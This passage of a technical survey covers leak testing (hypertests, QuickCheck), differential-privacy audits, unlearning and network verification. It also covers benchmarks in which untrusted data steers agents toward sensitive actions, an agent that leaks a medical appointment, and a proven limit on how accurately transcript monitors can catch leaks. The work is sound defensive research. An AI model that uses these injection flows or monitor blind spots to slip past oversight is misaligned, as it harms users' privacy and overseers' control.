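Cai and colleagues designed both NeuroTaint and TaintBench, but they fixed the scenarios and answers before comparing the detectors. The two systems scored almost identically on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists the work on both systems as not yet peer reviewed.

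TaintBench labels each scenario by its design, so a scenario counts as having a flow even if the agent ignores the untrusted data. When the agent used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model refused some of the attacks before reaching the sensitive action. If so, some of the flows that NeuroTaint appeared to miss never happened, but the scores do not show how many.

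## Experiments in testing programs for leaks

Label trackers such as FIDES raise false alarms because they report possible influence, whether or not it occurs. A tester can demonstrate actual influence by comparing two runs of a program, but ordinary testing tools check each run separately. In *Hypertesting* (2015), Kinder argued that developers needed automatic tools for finding violations of hyperproperties, like the ones they already had for finding crashes. He defined a hypertest as a set of test cases whose runs a tool judges together. A $k$-safety requirement needs only $k$ runs, so a hypertest for noninterference, where $k$ is 2, is a pair of test cases.

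A failing hypertest proves that the program violates the requirement. A passing one gives some confidence that it doesn't, but Kinder expected it to be difficult to say how much. Testers often measure line coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests execute, but Kinder pointed out that it means even less for hypertests than for ordinary tests. For example, if a tester runs the salary program with a salary of 40,000 and thresholds of 30,000 and 50,000, it prints "yes" and then "no", so she has executed every line. But she hasn't tested for a leak, because she changed the public input and kept the secret the same.

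### How a leak tester builds a pair

A tool that tests a program for noninterference works as follows:

1. The user marks each input and output as secret or public.
2. The tool chooses a value for every input, usually at random.
3. It copies these inputs and changes at least one of the secret ones.
4. It runs the program on both sets of inputs, from the same starting state.
5. It reports a leak if any public output differs.

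The tool copies the inputs in step 3 because two independent random choices would almost never agree on the public part. With a single 64-bit public input, they would agree on average once in $2^{64}$ attempts. Copying doesn't exclude any useful tests, since every pair with matching public inputs can still come up.

Kinder also suggests getting pairs of inputs by symbolically executing the self-composed program from the previous section. This produces inputs for both copies at once, and those inputs can be used as a pair to test the original program.

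As with the salary program, every difference the tool reports is a real leak if the program is deterministic and only the secret changed between the runs. If the program reads the clock or keeps data from the first run, the outputs might differ for another reason. The tool also reports leaks the program is meant to allow, such as a password checker's answer.

### Hypercoverage

Pasqua, Ceccato and Tonella (2024), in *Hypertesting of Programs*, proposed a replacement for line coverage that counts pairs of places in the code. In their example, `key` is secret, and `log` is both the public input and the public output:

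```
A   if key == 0:        log = key + 5
B   else if log == 0:   log = 5
C   else if key > 6:    log = key
D   else:               log = 0; key = 1
```

This program leaks. If `log` starts at 6, it ends at 5 when the key is 0 and at 0 when the key is 1.

Each run sets `log` on exactly one of the four lines, so a pair of runs corresponds to a pair of lines. There are ten pairs if order doesn't matter, but six of them cannot reveal a leak. A with A, B with B, D with D and A with B always produce equal outputs, because A runs only when the key is 0, so it always sets `log` to 5. B with C and B with D cannot occur, because both runs have the same public input, and B requires `log` to start at 0 while C and D require a nonzero value.

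The pairs worth testing are therefore A with C, A with D, C with C, and C with D. To cover C with C, a tester has to run the same line twice with different secrets, such as keys of 7 and 8. The second run would not increase line coverage.

Hypercoverage is the share of these pairs that the tests have covered. No tool can always work out which pairs are useless, so Pasqua and colleagues use an approximation. Their tool leaves out places that the inputs cannot affect and variables that never change, and it adds places that supply data to the outputs. Every violation covers at least one pair on the resulting list, but a test can reach both places in a pair without revealing a violation if the values happen to produce equal outputs.

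If the tool finds a leak, it reports the program as unsafe. If it finds none, it reports "likely safe" when hypercoverage is above a chosen threshold and gives no verdict otherwise. The coverage report would help with the trigger program by showing that random tests had never reached the line that prints the secret.

### How HyperFuzz and HyperEvo choose their tests

Pasqua and colleagues built two tools that test Java programs for noninterference. HyperFuzz generates random pairs of inputs. HyperEvo starts with random pairs and then uses an evolutionary search to get closer to the places it has not yet covered.

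To guide the search, HyperEvo calculates a distance $d(\ell,m)$ between a place $\ell$ in the code and the run on input $m$. This is the number of branch decisions that separate the run from $\ell$, plus a measure of how close the run came to taking the necessary branch. If a branch requires a key above 6, for example, a key of 5 is closer than a key of 2. For a pair of places and a pair of runs, the distance is

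$$\min\{\,d(\ell_1,m_1)+d(\ell_2,m_2),\ \ d(\ell_1,m_2)+d(\ell_2,m_1)\,\}$$

because either run may reach either place. HyperEvo adds a small penalty if the output variable has the same value in both runs. It keeps the most promising pairs, swaps values between them, replaces some values with random ones, and repeats the process.

As the paper defines it, a random replacement changes only one of the two runs, and HyperEvo rejects the change if the public inputs no longer match. HyperEvo can therefore try new secrets throughout the search, but all its public values come from the initial random inputs. If those inputs do not include the trigger program's $K$, the search will not find it.

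### Results on 34 Java programs

Pasqua and colleagues tested their tools on 34 programs, 14 of which leak, from IFSpec, a benchmark for tools that analyse information flow. They picked programs that their tools could handle, which excluded, for example, those that use Java's exceptions. Each tool could call the program under test up to 2,000 times. For comparison, they ran Phosphor, a label tracker for Java.

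| Tool | Leaky programs detected, out of 14 | False alarms, out of 20 | Correct answers, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphor | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| HyperFuzz | 12 | 0 | 32 |
| HyperEvo | 14 | 0 | 34 |

The last column overstates how well all three tools perform. For a secure program, it counts HyperFuzz and HyperEvo as correct if they find nothing, even if they stopped without reaching a verdict, so a tool that never reported anything would score 20.

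Both testing tools found three leaks that Phosphor missed, in programs where the secret affected the output through an implicit flow. Phosphor's false alarm came from a program that converts a number to a smaller type, which cuts off the part that depended on the secret. Phosphor still labeled the result as secret. A tool that compares outputs avoids both mistakes because it doesn't need to track how the secret travels through the program.

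However, this comparison is uneven because HyperFuzz and HyperEvo could try many inputs, while Phosphor had no comparable budget. A tracker can only detect flows in the runs it monitors, so Phosphor might have scored better with other inputs. Two of the five leaks Phosphor missed were on paths that HyperFuzz also failed to reach.

HyperFuzz and HyperEvo can be compared more fairly because they check pairs in the same way and had the same number of calls. The two leaks that only HyperEvo found required particular secret values. In those two programs, HyperFuzz covered 67% and 62% of the pairs of places, while HyperEvo covered 100% and 97%. Their coverage was almost identical on the other 32 programs. So information about which code had run helped to find two of the 14 leaks, and random pairs were enough to find the other 12.

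Even this experiment does not completely isolate the effect of access. The budget counts calls rather than time, so it leaves out the extra work of calculating distances. HyperFuzz is also not a pure black-box tester, because its published algorithm keeps the pairs that cover a goal and checks outputs only for those pairs.

Pasqua and colleagues also tested whether hypercoverage correlates with finding leaks. For each leaky program, they generated 1,000 random pairs of inputs and split them into groups of 100. As each group ran, they recorded its coverage so far and whether it had exposed the leak. The correlation was positive for every program, ranging from 0.13 to 1.00.

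This is weak evidence that coverage itself matters, because both quantities can only increase as a group runs more tests. The four programs with a correlation of 1.00 each had only one coverage goal, so coverage could only be zero or complete. Low coverage doesn't always mean that a tool has missed something. Both tools covered only 43% of the goals in one password program and 50% in another, and the authors found by hand that no valid pair of inputs could reach the rest.

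### Testing the rules of a label tracker

Comparing pairs of runs can also expose mistakes in a label tracker's rules. Designers normally rule out such mistakes with a proof, but they can waste a lot of time trying to prove a faulty design secure. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) used random testing to look for mistakes before attempting a proof.

"Testing Noninterference, Quickly" describes a small abstract machine that labels every number as secret or public. QuickCheck, a random-testing tool, generated programs for it in pairs that were identical except for their secret numbers. If both programs halted and an observer could tell their final memories apart, the machine's rules were faulty.

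One of these faults concerns writing to memory. Suppose the memory has two cells, both containing a public 0, and a program writes a public 1 to the cell whose address is a secret, either 0 or 1. The table shows what three possible rules would do:

| Rule for the write | Memory if the secret is 0 | Memory if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the number's public label | public 1, public 0 | public 0, public 1 |
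| Change the number's label to secret | secret 1, public 0 | public 0, secret 1 |
| Stop the program | no final memory | no final memory |

Under the rule in the top row, the observer learns the secret by reading the memory. Relabelling the number hides its value, but the observer can still see which cell now has a secret label. QuickCheck found a counterexample to each of these rules, but found none to the rule in the bottom row, the no-sensitive-upgrade check that Austin and Flanagan described.

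QuickCheck also simplifies the counterexamples it finds. For one fault, a typical random counterexample had 20 to 40 instructions, and the simplified version had four. Each counterexample is a pair of programs that differ only in their secrets, and the tool has to simplify both in the same way to preserve this.

#### How much the choice of test programs matters

Hriţcu and colleagues planted six faults in the machine's rules, one at a time, and measured how long QuickCheck took to find each one with five methods of generating programs. They used identical computers and stopped each search after five minutes. The table gives each method's time for a fault that makes the machine label the sum of a secret number and a public number as public.

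| How the tool generates programs | Average steps per run | Faults found, out of 6 | Time to find the addition fault | Tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random instructions | 0.5 | 4 | 83 s | 24,129 |
| More instructions that supply data or halt | 2.7 | 4 | 5.3 s | 11,466 |
| Also short sequences that work together | 3.9 | 6 | 0.56 s | 8,541 |
| Also more valid memory addresses | 4.2 | 6 | 0.03 s | 7,915 |
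| Instructions chosen while the program runs | 11.6 | 6 | 0.0009 s | 3,284 |

Random programs usually crash immediately because the machine's stack starts empty and most instructions need numbers on it. The method in the bottom row runs each program while writing it and adds only instructions that the machine can execute in its current state. It performs about one-seventh as many tests per second as the purely random method but finds the addition fault about 96,000 times faster.

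The faults, the computers and the time limit were the same for every method, so this experiment isolates the effect of the generator. The gain depends on access, because writing the better generators requires knowing what each instruction needs, and the best generator also has to see the machine's state after every instruction. Even with the best generator, some faults were much harder to find than others, and a fault in the rule for writing to memory took 1.2 seconds on average.

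#### Comparing internal states

Hriţcu and colleagues then added jumps and procedure calls to the machine, planted more faults, and varied what the tester compares. The hardest fault to find let a program delete the record of where a procedure should return.

| What the tester compares | Starting state | Average time over all faults | Time to find the hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final memory | empty | no average | not found in 5 minutes |
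| Whole final state | empty | 6.8 s | 52 s |
| Whole final state | arbitrary | 1.5 s | 16 s |
| State at every step | arbitrary | 0.22 s | 1.8 s |
| State after one step | arbitrary | 0.19 s | 0.03 s |
| State after one step | arbitrary but very small | 0.002 s | 0.0004 s |

Two runs can legitimately execute different instructions inside a branch that depends on a secret, so a tester who compares runs step by step skips the steps inside such branches and compares the rest in order.

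Checking every step instead of only the final state cut the average search time from 1.5 to 0.22 seconds, making the search about seven times faster. For the eight faults that involve jumps and calls, the speedup ranged from just under four times to 66 times. Both checks used the same machine, method of generating programs and starting states. However, QuickCheck discarded 69% of its tests when it compared only final states, because that comparison requires both runs to halt, and none when it compared every step. Part of the speedup therefore came from using runs that never finished, and the experiment doesn't show how large that part was.

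Being able to set the machine's internal state also helped. When tests could start with data already in memory and on the stack, the average time fell from 6.8 to 1.5 seconds. Some faults appear only in states that a program takes many instructions to reach, and a tester who can start in such a state doesn't have to find those instructions.

These methods weaken the guarantee that every reported difference is a real leak. Two runs might hold different values internally but overwrite them before producing any output, or a test might start in a state that the machine could never reach. Hriţcu and colleagues saw no false alarms from arbitrary starting data on the simple machine. They also proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a machine that passes the one-step comparison for all states satisfies the original requirement. But they first had to work out which internal differences were harmless,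 which they describe as the most creative part of a full security proof.

Testing was harder still for a more realistic machine with registers and memory that programs can allocate as they run. QuickCheck found all the faults the researchers planted there, and they later proved the machine secure. The proof revealed no mistakes in the label rules, but it revealed a serious one in the definition of when two stacks look the same. Testing had missed it because the code that generated random stacks also contained an error.

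### Looking for pairs in recorded logs

All these experiments let the tester choose the secrets. An operator who has only recorded logs can still search them for two runs that form a suitable pair. *Hyper pattern matching* (Waga and André, 2025) presents HypPAu, a tool for this search. In the paper's example of a noninterference violation, HypPAu looks for two stretches of log that start with the same public value and contain the same sequence of actions but end with different public values. It returns the position of each stretch, so the operator can see where the runs diverged.

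Waga and André prove that deciding whether the logs contain any match is NP-complete. The running time of their algorithm grows exponentially with the number of stretches it compares at once, but only polynomially with the length of the logs. Checking noninterference requires comparing only two stretches, and on several benchmarks that also compared two, HypPAu searched logs with thousands of entries in under a minute.

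The search can find only pairs that users have already produced. If nobody has repeated the same public actions with a different secret, the logs contain no evidence about whether the system leaks. A match proves a leak only if the system is deterministic and the logs include every public input, since an unrecorded setting that changed between the two stretches could also have caused the difference.

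## Audits of trained models with and without access to training and weights

To test a program for leaks, an auditor runs it twice and changes only the secret. When the secret is one person's record in a training set, each run trains a whole model, and the public output is the finished model or its answers. Membership inference means using that output to determine whether a record was in the training set. If a hospital published a model trained on patient files, an outsider who could tell that a person's file was in the training set would learn that the person had been a patient there.

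Noninterference is too strict a requirement for training. If changing one record never changed the model, changing all the records one after another wouldn't change it either, so the model could learn nothing from them. The usual requirement is differential privacy, which lets each record have a limited influence on the model.

### Differential privacy as a hyperproperty

Most training methods make random choices, so training twice on the same dataset gives two different models. Let $M(D)$ be the random model that method $M$ produces from dataset $D$, and call two datasets neighbours if one of them has exactly one extra record. The method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ in either order and every set $S$ of possible models,

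$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical. This is probabilistic noninterference, where the secret is whether the record is present. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 lets one record multiply the probability of a result by up to 2.7, and an $\varepsilon$ of 8 by nearly 3,000.

The term $\delta$ allows a small probability of complete failure. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, give the example of an algorithm that prints a unique identifier of its database with probability $\delta$ and prints 0 otherwise, yet satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0$. They suggest thinking of $\delta$ as about $10^{-8}$ and $\varepsilon$ as about 0.1.

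Differential privacy is a hyperproperty because it compares the models that training could produce from one dataset with those it could produce from another, so an auditor can't check it by looking at one model. It also isn't $k$-safety for any $k$. A method that ignored its data and picked weights at random would be differentially private, yet it could, with very small probability, produce any finite list of models. No such list therefore proves a violation with certainty, and an auditor can only reach a conclusion at some level of confidence.

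The standard way to meet the requirement is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. At each step, the trainer takes a random batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how to adjust the weights to improve the model's answer on that record. The trainer shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, averages the gradients, adds random noise, and uses the result to adjust the weights. The limit restricts how much one record can contribute, and the noise hides much of that contribution. A mathematical analysis then combines the privacy losses of all the steps into an upper bound on $\varepsilon$.

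The noise makes models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With a proven $\varepsilon$ of about 1, the best model in a 2022 comparison classified 60% of the photographs correctly. Getting above 80% required an $\varepsilon$ of about 8, while models without privacy protection exceed 99%. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 is a weak guarantee, so developers would like to know whether the true value is much lower than the proven bound.

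### From a membership guess to a bound on epsilon

An audit gives a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$. The auditor chooses a dataset and an unusual extra record, called a canary. She trains many models on the dataset alone and equally many on the dataset plus the canary. She then measures each model's loss on the canary, meaning how wrong its answer is, and guesses that the canary was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold.

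Let $\alpha$ be her false positive rate, the share of models without the canary for which she guesses "included". Let $\beta$ be her false negative rate, the share of models with the canary that she misses. If $S$ is the set of models for which she guesses "included", the definition of differential privacy gives

$$1-\beta\le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{1-\beta-\delta}{\alpha}$$

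Suppose she trains 200 models of each kind. She wrongly guesses "included" for 10 of the models without the canary and misses 40 of the models with it, so the observed rates are 5% and 20%. These would give $\ln(0.80/0.05)\approx2.8$, but she may have been lucky. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion, gives upper limits of 9.0% and 26.2%. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, the bound becomes

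$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{1-0.262-0.00001}{0.090}\approx 2.1$$

She can therefore reject a claim that $\varepsilon$ is 1 with at least 95% confidence. Her result is compatible with a claim of 10.

The number of models limits the $\varepsilon$ she can demonstrate. Even if she guessed correctly for all 400 models, the upper limit on each error rate would be 1.8% and the bound on $\varepsilon$ about 4. To demonstrate an $\varepsilon$ of 10 this way, she would need about 81,000 models of each kind and no wrong guesses.

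A low bound doesn't prove privacy, because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every way of guessing, while an audit tries only a few. HAMP, a defence without a privacy proof, hides how confident a model is in its answers. Modi and colleagues repeated an earlier attack on HAMP that uses only the labels the model predicts for shifted and mirrored copies of an image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 28.5% of the canaries in the training data. An auditor who relied on confidence scores would have underestimated the leak.

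### What queries can establish without training details

Gilbert and McMillan ask how many runs a tester needs to verify a claim of differential privacy. The tester can submit any database to the algorithm, as often as needed, and receives a random result each time. A valid test must have at least a 2/3 probability of accepting an algorithm that is private and of rejecting one that is clearly not.

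If $\delta=0$, no such test exists for a tester who knows nothing else about the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm always prints "ok" for one database, but for a neighbouring database it prints a patient's name instead about once in $10^{15}$ runs. The name has probability zero for the first database, so the algorithm is not $\varepsilon$-differentially private for any finite $\varepsilon$. The tester would need around $10^{15}$ runs to see the name, and however many runs she plans, an algorithm could print it too rarely for her to detect.

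Allowing $\delta>0$ makes verification possible, because the tester can ignore sufficiently rare results. A description of the algorithm from the owner also helps, even if the tester doesn't trust it. In the table, $n$ is the number of possible results, $t$ is the error the tester can tolerate, and $b$ is the probability of the rarest result. The entries leave out constant factors and, in the middle column, a factor that depends on $\varepsilon$.

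| Requirement | Runs per database with no description | Runs per database with an untrusted description |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta=0$ | impossible | $\ln n/(t^2b^2)$ are enough |
| $\delta>0$ | $n/t^2$ are enough | $\sqrt n/t^2$ are enough |

With $n = 10^6$ possible results and a tolerance of 0.01, the description reduces the number of runs from about $10^{10}$ to about $10^{7}$. If the tolerance must be as small as a typical $\delta$ of $10^{-8}$, both methods need more than $10^{16}$ runs. For a neural network whose weights are public, $n$ is the number of possible settings of the weights, so both methods would need too many runs to be practical.

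The description here is the full list of probabilities for each database. The tester first calculates whether the listed probabilities satisfy differential privacy, then runs the algorithm to check that its results fit the list. This check takes fewer runs than estimating the probabilities from scratch, and she will probably reject an algorithm if its owner's description is inaccurate enough to hide a violation. A partial description may not help. Gilbert and McMillan prove that if $\delta=0$, verification is generally still impossible when the tester knows only the average result for each database.

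They also prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a test needs only $r$ runs per database. If an algorithm clearly violates the guarantee, it does so on some pair of neighbouring databases. An attacker who has $r$ results from one of the two, without knowing which, can generate $r$ more from the first database and give both batches to the test. The test will probably accept if the batches came from the same database and reject if they didn't, so the attacker can tell which database produced her results. A test can therefore work with few runs only if an attacker could exploit any clear violation with equally few.

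### Audits with different levels of access

Modi and colleagues point out that papers on privacy audits use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. They instead describe access by what the auditor can see and what the auditor can insert. A full-state auditor sees the model after every training step, while a hidden-state auditor sees only the finished model. An input-space auditor inserts a test record, called a canary, while a gradient-space auditor can dictate the gradient that the canary contributes. The usual privacy proofs allow an attacker both full-state and gradient-space access.

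Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, gave auditors different amounts of access to training and weights. With the strongest access, the measured $\varepsilon$ matched the proven one, so nobody can prove a stronger privacy guarantee for DP-SGD without further assumptions. The match also required thousands of training runs in an artificial case where the dataset contained either one record or none. When the auditors worked under realistic restrictions, the measured $\varepsilon$ fell below the proven one.

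*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) describes a method that needs only two training runs and works with ordinary datasets. The auditor sees every update. At each step, she takes one noisy update that contains the canary's gradient and one that doesn't, and measures how far each points in the canary's direction. A run with thousands of steps therefore gives her thousands of observations, whereas an auditor who sees only the final model gets one observation from each model.

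The method also uses the fact that DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise. If the canary is in every batch, the measurements with and without it follow two bell curves of the same width. The auditor only has to estimate the distance $\mu$ between the curves in units of that width. If $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ are the upper limits on her error rates and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\mu\ \ge\ \Phi^{-1}(1-\bar\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar\beta)$$

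With the limits from the example above, 9.0% and 26.2%, $\mu$ is at least 1.98, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.9 at $\delta=10^{-5}$. Without the Gaussian assumption, the same guesses gave an $\varepsilon$ of only 2.1. In an experiment where the auditor had full access, Nasr and colleagues needed 100 million observations with the general formula to approach the proven $\varepsilon$, but only 1,000 with the Gaussian formula. Since the access was the same, the reduction came from knowing how the mechanism works.

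The method measures the privacy loss from individual training steps, then uses a composition theorem to combine these losses into a figure for the whole run. It is useful for finding programming errors in limiting gradients or adding noise, which are common and hard to notice. Nasr and colleagues found errors that earlier audits had missed.

Hidden-state audits still need many models. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used 200 models when training whole networks and 1,000 when training only the last layer. Modi and colleagues classify this audit and a 2025 audit by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot as nearly tight, meaning, for example, within 30% of the proven value.

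| Audit | What the auditor sees | Training runs | Measured $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversary Instantiation* | every update, with a dataset she chooses | thousands | close to the proven value |
| Nasr and colleagues | every update | 2 | close to the proven value |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | the finished model | 200 or 1,000 | nearly tight |
| Modi and colleagues | the finished model | 400 | 0.47 to 3.46, with a proven value of 10 |

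The studies used different networks, datasets and canaries, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of access. The hidden-state figures also rely on the Gaussian assumption. Modi and colleagues warn that this can inflate the estimate, and they give counterexamples in which it is invalid. Without the assumption, an audit with 100 models of each kind could not demonstrate an $\varepsilon$ above about 3.3, even if every guess was right.

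*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, a 2025 review, concludes that audits that are both efficient and tight exist for simple mechanisms but remain "far from reach" for DP-SGD, even with strong access. This seems to conflict with the two-run result, perhaps partly because the review also calls for end-to-end audits, while Nasr and colleagues audit single steps and infer the rest.

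### A filter that lowers the measurement but not the proven bound

Modi and colleagues tried to reduce the $\varepsilon$ that audits measure. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly removes the records with the largest gradients in each class. The filter scores each record using only that record and the current model, which already contains the privacy noise, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering and the proof still gives the same $\varepsilon$.

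The table shows hidden-state audits of small image-classification networks with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 10. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The researchers altered the adversarial image slightly to make a model misclassify it. The low-variance image lies in the direction in which the training data vary least.

| Dataset | Canary | Measured $\varepsilon$ without the filter | With the filter |
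|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial image | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | low-variance image | 2.93 | 0 |
| MNIST | mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| MNIST | adversarial image | 3.03 | 0 |
| MNIST | low-variance image | 3.46 | 0 |

Changing only the canary raised the result on CIFAR-10 from 0.47 to 2.93. An auditor who tried only mislabelled images would have greatly underestimated the leak.

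The filtered results are harder to interpret because the filter removes unusual records, including canaries. The audit may therefore mostly measure how well the filter finds canaries. Modi and colleagues accept that either the true $\varepsilon$ is lower or better audits are needed. They tried to design a canary that the filter would miss, but the filter removed every version, on average within the first 17 of 100 passes through the data.

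An attacker with more access did much better. In one test, she inserted 500 canary gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group and exposed the second. This raised the measured $\varepsilon$ from 4.43 to 27.26, about the highest value measurable with 400 models under the Gaussian assumption. The figure covers 1,100 records together, so it doesn't contradict the proven bound of 10 for one record. But the test shows that a filter that hides a canary from one auditor can reveal others to an auditor who controls gradients and knows the filter's settings.

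Audits also depend on which change to the data they test. Adding or removing a record tests whether someone can detect a person's membership. If membership is already known, as when everyone knows that a person was a patient, the secret is the content of her record, and the relevant test replaces that record with a different one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so when $\delta=0$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a record can weaken to $2\varepsilon$ for replacing one. *Beyond Membership* (2025) develops audits for replacement.

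DP-SGD does not protect the prompts that people send to a finished model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a test of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, after DP-SGD training with an $\varepsilon$ of 2, 4 or 8. At all three settings, someone who saw the network's internal values for a new prompt could pick out the right prompt from 1,500 candidates every time.

### Why weights cannot prove that a record was not used

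Some privacy laws let people ask a company to delete their data. If the company has already trained a model on a person's record, deleting the file doesn't remove the record's influence on the model. The company can remove that influence by retraining without the record, but this is expensive. In approximate unlearning, the company instead adjusts the existing weights to bring them close to what retraining would have produced.

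Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this definition fails because different datasets can yield the same model. For example, if training consists of averaging the data, and the data are 1, 2 and 3, the model is the number 2. If someone asks the company to delete the record "2", retraining on 1 and 3 gives the same model, so a company that retrained would have the same weights as one that did nothing.

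A step of ordinary gradient descent depends on a batch only through its average gradient, so two batches with the same average change a neural network's weights in the same way, even if only one of them contains a particular patient's record. An inspector with a complete copy of the weights therefore can't prove that the record was never used. She may find strong evidence that it was, for example if the model can complete the patient's long case number.

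Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a claim about the algorithm the company ran. The company can make this claim auditable by using an algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. A list of batches compiled after training would be weak evidence, because the company could replace a batch with another with the same average gradient. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) similarly defines an unlearning algorithm as an update method together with a certificate, and treats experimental results alone as insufficient.

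Another approach is to test what the model still reveals, rather than how the company produced it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" and replaces them with a test of statistical independence on the model's outputs. This is easier to check, but a company could pass the test without having retrained anything.

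### Pairing two copies of a network

A model's weights are the result of one training run, so they don't show which models other datasets would have produced. But they specify exactly how the network turns each input into an answer, so if a requirement concerns the network's inputs, an analyst with the weights can prove things that no number of queries could establish.

Suppose a bank uses a neural network for loan decisions and wants to show that changing an applicant's sex, with everything else the same, never changes the decision. This requirement is noninterference with sex as the secret input, and it is a 2-safety property because the network is deterministic. A verifier can apply self-composition by giving two copies of the network the same applicant, except for sex, and using a solver to search for a case where the decisions differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the requirement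 holds for every applicant in the range searched.

For example, let $x$ be an applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 10, and let $g$ be 0 or 1 depending on sex. A network with two hidden units calculates the score

$$s(x,g)=\max(0,\,x-3)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,g-x)$$

and the bank approves the loan if the score is at least 1. The network uses $g$, so a label tracker would mark every decision as dependent on sex. The verifier looks for an income at which $s(x,0)$ and $s(x,1)$ fall on different sides of 1. If $x\ge1$, the second term is zero for both values of $g$, so the scores are equal. If $x<1$, the first term is zero and the second is at most 0.5, so the bank rejects both applications. No income gives different decisions.

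The difficulty grows with the number of hidden units. Each unit in this kind of network either outputs zero or passes its input on, so a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of these two behaviors, and a pair of copies can have up to $2^{2n}$, or about $10^{30}$ when $n = 50$. Verifiers rule out many combinations at once by calculating the range of values each unit can take, but the work still grows exponentially in the worst case.

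The proof also covers only the input the analyst changed. If the network can infer sex from an applicant's occupation, changing only the entry for sex won't reveal this inference.

### What sampling can guarantee

Sampling gives a weaker result, but the number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* introduces a logic in which a formula has a numerical value instead of being true or false. The value can combine averages, minimums and maximums over a system's runs. For an average of values between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent samples needed to estimate it within $t$ at confidence $1-\gamma$:

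$$N\ \ge\ \frac{(b-a)^2\ln(2/\gamma)}{2t^2}$$

Suppose the bank wants to know the share of applicants whose decision would change with their sex. Each sample is a pair of queries, scored 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they don't. To estimate the share within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the bank needs 18,445 pairs, regardless of the network's size. Estimating an average over training runs to the same precision takes the same number of samples, but each sample is then a newly trained model.

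Many security requirements concern the worst case. To check probabilistic noninterference, for instance, a tester has to estimate the probability of an output under two secrets and then find the inputs for which the probabilities differ most. The formula in the paper fixes only the public input when calculating these probabilities. Taken literally, it gives 0 for a program that prints a uniformly random secret bit, so each calculation has to fix the secret too.

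No fixed number of samples guarantees an accurate estimate of a maximum. The paper's method keeps the highest values, such as the top 5%, and fits a curve to them to estimate the maximum. This assumes that the largest values follow a regular pattern visible in the sample. The program with the 64-bit trigger violates that assumption, because a sample would almost certainly contain only zeros.

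## Experiments with monitors that read language-model transcripts

A company that offers a language model as a service can have a second model read each transcript (the record of one request and its response) and block any that look unsafe. This can catch some privacy failures. In a test from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a user asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 for a shared Saturday schedule so a member of the household could plan a driving route. The agent's message included another person's medical appointment, which was on the same calendar page as the errands. Anyone who reads the message can see that the appointment doesn't belong there.

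Suppose a customer asks a shared assistant for the delivery address on her account, and it replies with an ordinary street address. If the service has mixed up two customers' records, the address may be someone else's, but the transcript looks the same as a correct one.

### The most that one transcript can reveal

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) derives a limit on the balanced accuracy that any monitor can achieve from a single transcript. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaking transcripts that the monitor blocks and the share of clean transcripts that it approves. A monitor that blocks everything scores 50%, and so does one that approves everything.

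Let $P_0$ be the distribution of clean transcripts, $P_1$ the distribution of leaking ones, and $A$ the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\big[P_0(A)+1-P_1(A)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[P_0(A)-P_1(A)\big]$$

The total-variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$ is the largest value that $P_0(A)-P_1(A)$ can take for any set $A$. Therefore

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\ \le\ \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

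A monitor reaches this limit if it approves exactly those transcripts that are more likely to come from a clean session than from a leaking one. Making random choices doesn't let a monitor exceed the limit, because a randomized monitor's score is an average of the scores of deterministic monitors.

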